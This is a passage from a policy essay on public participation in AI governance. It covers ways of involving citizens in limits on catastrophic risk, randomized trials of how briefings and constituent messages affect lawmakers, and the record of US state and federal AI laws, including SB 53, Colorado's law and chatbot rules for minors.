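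Her argument applies to catastrophic risk, but she is wary of the subject. In the podcast interview she called talk of human extinction "very unhelpful" and said it tended to obscure more pressing concerns. This is in tension with her principle that everybody's opinion counts, which would entitle citizens who fear extinction to put it on the agenda.

Reviewers liked Harding's goal more than her evidence. Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, recommends the book for teaching inclusive consensus-building. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, agrees that innovators can't be left to decide the future alone, but calls Harding's three cases "curious examples" because private companies now drive space exploration, reproductive rights bitterly divide Americans, and the open internet made surveillance easier. Harding can reply that she doesn't present the internet as a lasting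 success. Her book has a chapter on the internet after the attacks of September 2001, and she writes that AI's developers are working in an environment of "shattered trust".

Chesterman's other criticism is harder to answer. Harding wants "a myriad of citizens" to shape AI, but much of her history is about a few powerful people: three American presidents, Margaret Thatcher, the philosopher Mary Warnock and Al Gore. Harding herself concludes that technology needs strong political leadership, though she also praises "normal people in meeting rooms". Her cases may show that public involvement works when a leader is willing to act on it, which is less encouraging for citizens without such a leader.

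The Morning Star complains that Harding's "we" means official society and that the labour movement gets "zero mentions". A review on Nordot, a news platform, reports that she advises readers to join a union and write to their representatives. Both reviewers could be right if she recommends unions to individuals but doesn't treat unions as a political force. The Nordot reviewer thinks politicians and companies aren't really listening anyway, and Halpern thinks Harding is perhaps a bit too hopeful.

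Harding answers such pessimism with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which rival superpowers agreed to during the Cold War. But only two countries could reach space then, as the Morning Star notes, while many more companies and governments can build AI.

### Four degrees of inclusion

"Including the public" can mean anything from sending people a leaflet to giving them a veto. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Most proposals for including the public in decisions about AI can be sorted into four levels of participation.

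People can inform themselves by reading large frontier developers' safety policies, which California requires the developers to publish. They may not learn much, however, because Stelling and colleagues gave the policies they assessed a median score of 18%.

Officials or companies can also consult people. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries about topics including their hopes for AI. The company collected the answers within a week, but it alone decided what to do with them.

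In deliberation, participants hear evidence, question specialists and argue with one another before they reach a view. Meta tried this in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, who met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

Finally, the public can share the decision, for instance through a referendum or through citizens with votes on a licensing board. None of the company exercises that Landemore describes gave the public this power. The 2023 experiment came closest, because its principles were used to train a real model. But the new "constitution" that Anthropic published for its AI, Claude, in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself.

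### How much catastrophic risk may a training run carry?

A training run is the process in which a developer builds a model's abilities from data. A government that wanted to limit the chance of any single run leading to a catastrophe would have to answer several questions, which call for different kinds of judgement.

| Question | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe? | Mainly values |
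| How likely is this run to cause one? | Technical |
| Which safeguards would reduce the chance, and what would they cost? | Technical |
| How much risk are the expected benefits worth? | Mainly values |
| How certain must the estimate be before the run starts? | Both |
| Who can stop a run that exceeds the limit? | Political and legal |

Suppose the government proposes limiting the risk of catastrophe to one in 10,000 per run. If developers carry out 50 runs a year for ten years, each at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. With a limit of one in a million, it is about 0.05%. A mathematician can calculate these chances, but can't say which one people should accept in return for better medicines or higher incomes.

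It may also matter that nearly everyone exposed to the risk had no choice about it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

Even the technical part involves choices. Suppose the limit is one in 5,000, and one team of specialists puts the risk of a run at one in 1,000 while another puts it at one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 2,000, so the run is too dangerous. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is one in 10,000, so the run can go ahead. Statisticians can explain the difference, but a government that fears allowing a catastrophe more than losing a useful model has a reason to use the ordinary average, which is more cautious.

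The four degrees would give the public different roles here. If the government only informs people, it publishes the limit and each run's estimated risk. If it consults them, it invites comments on a draft. In a deliberative process, citizens might question both teams of specialists, compare the consequences of several limits and recommend one. The legislature could share the decision with citizens by requiring the regulator to choose a limit within the range they recommended.

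This division of labour also addresses much of the concern about secrecy and speed. Citizens can debate what chance of a biological attack is acceptable without learning how to carry one out. They can set the limit in advance and leave specialists with security clearance to apply it when a decision must be made within hours. Scientists apply the fourteen-day rule in a similar way, without waiting for a national debate before each experiment.

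Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Ziosi and colleagues say the field has no stable scientific consensus, so a numerical limit might give false reassurance. Citizens might do better to recommend a condition that inspectors can check, such as no training run without a tested way to shut it down.

### Participation as decoration

Some people who want more democracy also criticize public participation, because they worry that a company will hold a consultation, publicize it, and then do what it had always planned. Arnstein had already classed informing and consulting as tokenism when participants had no power to make anyone heed their views.

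OpenAI's experience gives critics some support. In 2023 its "democratic inputs" programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of asking the public about AI. International Policy Digest calls such exercises a step in the right direction but criticises them for not binding the company. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. Ziosi and colleagues report that critics make a related charge of "pluralism washing" against technical efforts to make models reflect many viewpoints, saying these efforts leave bias and unequal power untouched.

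Public consultation that has no influence on decisions can do harm. A company may cite it as a reason not to have binding rules, and participants may refuse to take part again. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 48.7% of respondents already said that a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything.

The best reply is to make the results harder to ignore. A public body, rather than the company, can choose the question and the witnesses before the company has committed its money. The government can promise to answer every recommendation in writing by a fixed date. A useful test is to ask the organisers beforehand which answer would change their plans, because if they can't name one, the exercise is only for show.

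Landemore's own proposal shows how hard it is to include the public. She wants AI companies to run the first stage, using their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months and summarise what they say. Online deliberation would follow, then national citizens' assemblies and a global one that could amend or replace the earlier results. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that models' answers often reflect more extreme values than the average person's. She argues that governments can't reach so many people quickly, and that the slower stages would correct the first. She wants the later stages to have official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

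She expects the final document to gain influence without a court to enforce it, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. But she says this takes decades, while the main reason for starting with chatbots is that there may be only a few years.

### What inclusion would need in order to change policy

The people included can change policy only if they want something different from what insiders would have chosen. If citizens recommend a limit of one in 12,000 and the regulator was already going to set one in 10,000, the citizens have hardly changed the rule, although the public may trust it more.

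They also have to reach a decision-maker who is still undecided, with a recommendation precise enough to write into a rule, such as "no training run without a tested shutdown" rather than "AI should be safe."

The decision-maker then needs a reason to follow the recommendation when it is inconvenient, such as a legal duty or a fear of losing votes. Someone with power over developers also has to enforce the limit, even when a company warns that a rival abroad will go ahead without one.

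## Experiments on whether informing lawmakers changes what they do

About 48.5% of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI's staff later signed its statement, but the campaign's records can't show how many would have signed anyway. Politicians who care about a subject tend to seek out information on it, so they differ from their colleagues before anyone briefs them. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) gives an example from a southern US state. Representatives who had served in the military cosponsored (publicly put their names to) 10.4% of the bills on veterans' affairs, while other representatives cosponsored 5.4%. The veterans may have understood the bills better, or they may just have cared more. Observational research on AI policy, such as *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), has the same problem.

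In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which legislators get a briefing. With enough legislators, the two groups will be alike in party, interests and everything else that affects their behaviour. If an insider issues a public warning halfway through, both groups hear it. So if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the briefing must be the cause. The researchers have to count everyone they chose to brief, including those who refused to meet, because otherwise they would again be comparing keen politicians with the rest.

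### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran such a trial on AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, using six versions of a message. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar held that December, or attended it.

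Expert information raised this response by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

Both figures are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. As an illustration, if 5% respond, expert information would bring in 14 more offices per thousand and a story 17 more; if 15% respond, the gains would be 42 and 51. Reply rates to emails give a rough idea of what is plausible. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes a Cornell trial that sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators, in which 17.3% of the messages written by people got a reply. But those messages looked like letters from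 constituents, and replying to a constituent is different from clicking on a think tank's link.

A click is also weak evidence of influence. An aide may have opened the link and closed it immediately, and some of the extra clicks may have come only because a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting than an organisation's home page. The trial did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, supported a bill or voted differently.

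Other email trials suggest that what attracts clicks depends on the subject and the reader. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a trial on health research in which figures on the local economic impact raised interest among Democrats but not Republicans. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (2025) covers five trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to politicians who had already championed the issue of substance use. The results may not apply to politicians with no interest in it. In four trials on climate change, by contrast, a plain message got more clicks than versions with emotional language, striking numbers or appeals to social norms. A technique that worked for facial recognition may therefore not work for human extinction.

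### Briefings and support for bills

Zelizer tested whether briefing legislators changes what they publicly support. The trial covered 76 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. For each member, Zelizer randomly chose four bills to explain in a one-to-one meeting and used the other twelve as a comparison. This produced 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without.

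Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. The estimated effect amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships from 76 briefings. Every member would have heard of the bills that reached a floor debate, yet the effect was about as large for those bills as for the rest. This suggests the briefings did more than remind members that a bill existed.

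One bill contained a drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Members who heard about it were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. This is weaker evidence than the main result because it comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, but it suggests that information can change votes and can reduce support as well as raise it.

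The circumstances favoured the briefings. The legislature had few staff, no veterans' committee and no registered lobbyists for veterans, so members had few other sources of information. Zelizer worked for the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus and held the meetings in person, according to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. A researcher who designed the trial may be better prepared than an ordinary aide.

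Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023) returned to the same legislature a year later to test whether an outsider could do as well. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed one randomly chosen group of members, and a caucus staffer gave another group the same kind of information. Both met most of the members assigned to them. Members cosponsored 16.3% of bills without a briefing, 13.5% of those assigned to the campaigner and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer.

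Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates, but their own adjusted figures are less clear. By chance, the staffer had drawn two bills that were popular anyway. Allowing for this cuts the staffer's effect from about ten points to four, with a margin of error of six points either way, so the effect could well be zero. The campaigner's result is more informative, because a fall of 1.2 points with a margin of about four makes a gain as large as Zelizer's unlikely.

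Camp and colleagues also ran three trials in a northern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. Lobbyists for colleges emailed roughly 200 members each time about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the first two trials, every member got the request, and some also got a one-page research report. Members who got the report were slightly less likely to tweet (1.4% against 2.9% in the first trial and 2.4% against 3.4% in the second), but chance could explain both differences. In the third trial, the comparison group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and nobody in either group tweeted.

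These trials are good evidence that attaching a report to a lobbyist's email doesn't produce many tweets, but they provide little evidence about lobbying at its most effective. The bills were nearly finished, and lobbyists may have more influence when they help to draft a bill or persuade a committee chair to take it up. *Writing Your Representatives*, an article assessing letter-writing as a way to campaign on AI safety, adds that lobbyists usually rely on long relationships, which one or two messages can't reproduce.

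### Messages from constituents and votes

The largest effects on votes come from constituents. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a trial during a 2011 campaign for a law requiring Michigan's schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, told them about the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Those assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls made no further difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few constituents that even 22 calls seem like a lot.

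An earlier trial by Bergan in New Hampshire found a gain of 20 points from about three emails per legislator, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, which makes such a large effect from so few emails more plausible. Both trials took place inside real campaigns by coalitions that had agreed to the research (MSUToday, 2023), so they show what ordinary campaigning can do, but each covered a single bill. Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a well-publicised, polarising issue.

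From these calls and emails, legislators learned what some voters wanted, but probably little about the policy itself. The political scientists Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of information about public opinion more directly. In 2008 they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. An accurate local poll about AI might therefore move votes as well as a technical briefing would, but in whichever direction voters already lean.

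AI could also make messages from constituents less persuasive. In the Cornell trial, legislators answered 15.4% of emails written by GPT-3, an early language model, almost as high a share as for emails written by people. If offices suspect that software wrote some of their mail, they may give less weight to all of it.

### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured whether governments adopted a policy, rather than how lawmakers voted. The trial involved 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention of the national association of municipalities. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

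Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. In the comparison group, 31.7% reported using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10.4 points, narrowly missing statistical significance at the 5% level. Because most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the estimated gain across all of them was smaller, at about 39 extra towns per thousand invitations.

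Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes the mayors' answers more credible because the officials had less reason to please the researchers. The officials' beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, so the information must have spread within town halls. Hjort and colleagues did not measure whether tax payments rose, but relied on earlier trials, including one in Peru where a simple letter raised compliance by 10%.

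In a separate experiment, the same researchers offered 764 municipal officials findings on programmes for young children. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 on average to see a study's results, and they changed their beliefs more after learning about large studies than small ones. But about a quarter did not change their beliefs.

### Why some trials worked and others did not

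| Trial | Who provided the information | Action measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Legislature's own caucus | Cosponsoring a bill | Up 5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, veterans' bills | Citizen campaigner | Cosponsoring a bill | None detected |
| Camp and colleagues, college funding | Lobbyists | Tweeting support | None detected |
| Bergan, Michigan | Constituents | Voting for a bill | Up 11 to 12 points |
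| Bergan, New Hampshire | Constituents | Voting for a bill | Up 20 points |
| Hjort and colleagues | Mayors' association and universities | Sending tax reminders | Up 10 points for those who attended, narrowly short of significance |

Votes changed the most in these trials and tweets barely changed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lawmakers simply did whatever was easiest for them. However, voting for an anti-bullying law may be politically easy, because members have to vote on it anyway and few voters favour bullying. An action can be easy because it takes little effort or because it carries little political risk, and none of these trials varied the two separately.

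Lawmakers' prior views explain more of the results. Zelizer used how often each member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills to estimate how likely that member was to support a bill. Briefings made little difference to members who rarely agreed with the sponsor. For members with an average level of agreement, they roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%. This also fits the Brazilian mayors, most of whom already wanted more tax revenue and learned a cheap way to get it from the research. But Zelizer couldn't assign prior views at random, so members who agreed with the sponsor may have differed in other ways. Prior views also can't explain why the campaigner failed with similar bills in the same chamber.

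Party control explains little of the pattern, since caucus staff and the campaigner both briefed lawmakers under the same Republican supermajority. In Michigan, Bergan found no reliable difference between the parties. But none of these trials tested what happens when party leaders have told their members to oppose a bill.

The results fit best with differences in who delivered the message. Constituents and an in-house staffer succeeded where lobbyists and an outside campaigner did not. In a trial by Yan, which Camp and colleagues cite, a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on legislators' support for the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. The exception is another trial they cite, by Grose and colleagues, in which lobbyists raised legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points after taking their aides to dinner.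 Donating may also help people get meetings with senior policymakers. When a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, senior policymakers took part three to four times as often if the office knew that the members were campaign donors.

The effect of persuading an official depends partly on whether that official can act alone. A Brazilian mayor who is convinced can order the letters. In a 99-member chamber where a bill needs 50 votes, a campaign that gained 12 votes would pass the bill if 40 members already supported it, but not if only 30 did. Judging by the four-point gain among all the mayors invited, they were no easier to persuade than legislators, but each success led directly to a policy. For AI risk, the closest equivalents are ministers who can fund a testing body and committee chairs who can demand documents.

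### Whether one briefing influences other lawmakers

ControlAI expects its supporters to persuade their colleagues, and a trial that compares individual members could miss this. If briefed members persuade unbriefed ones, the two groups will look alike and the briefing will seem to have had no effect.

The evidence on whether legislators influence one another is mixed. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico experiment in 2014 and estimated that its total effect was nearly twice as large when he included influence between legislators. Coppock (2016), *Information Spillovers*, corrected a coding error in that analysis, and Zelizer counts it among the studies that found no substantial influence of this kind. Zelizer's own second study, however, found that unbriefed legislators took cues from briefed ones they worked closely with. A briefing also had more effect on a legislator whose close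 colleague had received one. These findings support ControlAI's approach, but they come from veterans' bills that few people opposed.

### How far this applies to AI risk

Many lawmakers have no settled view on a new subject, so information should influence them more. Legislatures in states with little experience of AI policy responded more to Schiff and Schiff's emails. But those emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, and most members of Congress have since taken a public position on AI. Members who haven't, and state legislators, are probably easier to influence.

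AI is also becoming more partisan. According to Grossmann in *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi finds that party alignments affect which states adopt AI policies aimed at consumer protection and which favour economic development. Jacobson and colleagues found that bipartisan support weakens once a bill touches an older dispute. Zelizer found that briefings widened the gap between supporters and sceptics of a bill. They could also widen the gap between the parties if they mainly persuade people who are already inclined to agree. Group discussion may partly counter this, since another of Zelizer's experiments suggested that support for bills divided less along party lines when legislators deliberated together.

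The measures that campaigners want are also harder to win support for. Of the sixteen veterans' bills, six reached the floor and only one drew any opposing votes, and tax reminders are cheap and uncontroversial. A ban on superintelligence would impose large costs on rich companies that can lobby against it. The mayors could also look at several trials showing that reminders work, whereas a briefing on loss of control has to rely on laboratory tests, incidents and expert opinion. The experiments on informing policymakers are therefore more relevant to modest measures, such as a duty to report AI incidents, than to a ban.

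Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do. They received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. The paper estimates that changing the result of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The federal figure is little more than a guess, because it comes from scaling up for population and then doubling, but it would surely take more messages in Congress than in Michigan.

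A campaign could learn more by randomizing its own briefings. Suppose it briefed 200 of 400 British MPs, chosen at random, and 13.5% of them then supported an amendment, compared with 8% of the other 200. That difference would match Zelizer's effect but fall just short of statistical significance. It would help to copy Zelizer's design by briefing each MP on two of eight proposals, chosen at random, and comparing that MP's support for those two with their support for the other six.

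## From hearings to law to company conduct: the record on AI

The trials of briefings mostly measured nothing beyond a vote or a cosponsorship. To find out what happens after that, researchers have to examine how actual AI laws and promises affect what the companies they are meant to influence do.

### How many AI laws there are

Congress enacted 147 AI-related measures between January 2020 and March 2025, according to *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Most were parts of the yearly bills that authorise defence spending. One required the Coast Guard to keep assessing uncrewed vessels and report on them. Another allowed grants for school cadet programmes to teach a dozen subjects, including AI. Most of the 147 commissioned studies or assessments, brought people together or supported research and training,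 and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems.

Stanford HAI counts 25 American federal laws on AI from 2016 to 2025. Its count is lower than ETO's mostly because it treats a large bill with many AI provisions as one law, while ETO can list each section separately.

State legislatures have been busier. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 10 state AI laws passed in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The 2025 total differs in other trackers, including MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* and Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

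| Source | State AI laws in 2025 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 150 | Laws whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence" |
| MultiState | 144 | AI-related laws, out of 1,208 bills introduced |
| Brennen | 159 | AI laws, not including 37 on data centres |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 | Bills passed that could affect companies' development or use of AI, out of 210 |

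The first three totals are close, but the last suggests that only a small share of these laws affect private companies much. The pace slowed slightly in 2026. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2026 laws came from 29 states, down from 39, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

None of these totals measures the laws' effects. Stanford HAI's count includes Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, which limits what the government may restrict, and gives it the same weight as a law that creates a new safety duty. A law that weakens an earlier one also adds to the count. All the totals count laws once they are enacted, whether or not any agency has enforced them or any company has changed its conduct.

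ETO's period also ended shortly before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, its most concrete AI law so far. The act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to share intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

### The moratorium and the fight over preemption

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The opposition was less firm than that vote suggests. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version. She then withdrew from the deal, and the moratorium's supporters voted to drop it.

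State legislators and 40 attorneys general lobbied Congress against the moratorium and succeeded in stopping it. Within four months, California passed laws on frontier models and companion chatbots, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier models in December. The moratorium would probably have prevented the states from enforcing these laws.

By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When Congress did not pass it, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It left states free to legislate on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI.

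In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

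Threats can influence legislators even if they have no legal force. Brennen thinks the order may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws and steered others towards the subjects it exempted. States enacted 28 laws on data centres and 14 on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. But both subjects were popular anyway, and the states that passed no new AI law do not seem to be the ones with the most to lose. They had more broadband funding on average, at $921 million compared with $742 million for the others, but counting California, which Brennen expected to legislate later in the year, among the states with new laws would reverse the comparison.

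Congress has come closer to passing a law of its own. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought that blocking state laws would make it do more harm than good.

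The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to be open about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which stronger state rules would survive. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but a state that allowed thirty days could not keep its own. It would be harder to compare a state that requires audits but no incident reports with one that requires incident reports but no audits.

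### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill placed duties on AI developers, the companies that rent them computing power, and auditors. It also required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In a veto message quoted by the California State Assembly, he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

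Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but policymakers stayed engaged. Newsom appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, used their work in a lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that they must send the state's emergency office a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

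Legislators weakened the bill before the final vote. In July 2025 they added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed it. Developers only have to disclose whether they use one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same reversal in New York. It concludes that the toughest state bills have failed, while bills close to what companies already do have passed. Illinois may be an exception, since its legislators passed a bill in 2026 that requires yearly outside audits.

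This makes SB 53's effect on conduct hard to see. Most leading developers had a safety framework before the law existed, because they had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Still, there are some signs that the law changed what they publish. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change over time, Zhu (2026) found that Anthropic issued four versions of a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" between December 2025 and July 2026. In it the company promises, in almost the same words as the statute, to justify any material change within thirty days. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions, so readers can't check its published list of changes.

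Other companies also made changes as California's deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, though some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. European deadlines were approaching too, so the changes can't all be attributed to California.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. The law does let the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

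### Colorado's repealed law and Texas's reduced one

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that software used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate. It did not focus on catastrophic risks. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations. Legislators tried to narrow it in 2025, could not agree, and postponed it to mid-2026.

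Colorado's legislators then replaced the law before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new bill was introduced on 1 May 2026, passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the new law dropped the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general.

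Someone whose mortgage application fails because of such software will get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to reconsider. But the lender no longer has to check in advance whether the software treats some groups unfairly. The original act passed but was never enforced, so after two years of work on it, no change in company conduct can be attributed to its enforcement.

Federal pressure may have contributed to Colorado's retreat from its AI law, but the retreat began earlier. Polis had doubts from the start, and legislators began trying to weaken the law months before Trump's order. It was the only state law that the order mentioned by name, as Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April to block the law probably hastened the retreat. The Justice Department joined the case,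 arguing that the law would force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias.

Texas cut back its AI bill before passing it. The bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's when Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced it in December 2024. According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, he rewrote it in March 2025 after complaints from business and free-market groups. *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, a note from the law firm Davis Polk, instead connects the cuts with Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI. The two explanations are compatible, since opponents of the bill could point to the order.

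According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, many of the final law's requirements apply only to government agencies, and its bans on conduct by private companies require intent. An employer whose hiring software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones would break the Texas law only if it meant to discriminate. Colorado's original act would have required the employer to check for such a disparity.

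Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium. In a message from the Office of the Texas Governor, he said he was signing because nobody knew what federal law would eventually require. Texas went ahead despite the prospect of preemption and the risk of losing federal money.

### The bereaved parents' hearing and chatbots for minors

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee how AI chatbots had harmed their children. Two of them, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, had each lost a teenage son to suicide. Chatbot companies changed their products for minors around the same time, and the dates help show whether the hearing caused the changes.

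| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children |
| 26 August | Raine and his wife sue OpenAI, which says the same day that it is planning parental controls |
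| 29 August | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children |
| 16 September | The parents testify, and hours earlier OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls |
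| 13 October | California enacts SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| 28 October | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

OpenAI promised parental controls two weeks before the hearing, so the testimony can't have caused that promise. The lawsuit is a much more likely cause, because OpenAI responded to it the same day. Meta's change came two weeks after the Reuters story, though a senator had opened an investigation in between. OpenAI may have timed its announcement about users' ages for the hearing, but it had probably been working on the idea for some time.

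Of the changes on the list, Character.AI's decision is the most likely to have resulted from lawmakers' attention. It was the largest, and came six weeks after the hearing and a day after the senators' bill. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing several lawsuits from families, who could win damages whatever Congress did. The hearing may have added to the pressure, but it would be wrong to give it most of the credit.

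California legislators introduced SB 243 in January and passed it days before the parents testified, so the hearing did not produce that law either. The law requires companion chatbots to tell users they are not human, follow a protocol if a user talks about suicide, and apply extra safeguards for minors.

State legislators then quickly took up the subject. By Brennen's count, they introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in 2026, and 14 had become law by July. Eight of those laws were in states fully controlled by Republicans and six in states fully controlled by Democrats, although Republicans were more likely to want strict age checks and parental supervision. In this case, attention led to new laws and changes in company conduct through several routes at once. It is not yet clear whether fewer young people have come to harm. Companies can count how many parents turn on the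 controls, but teenagers can lie about their age or move to a chatbot that has no controls.

### The EU AI Act

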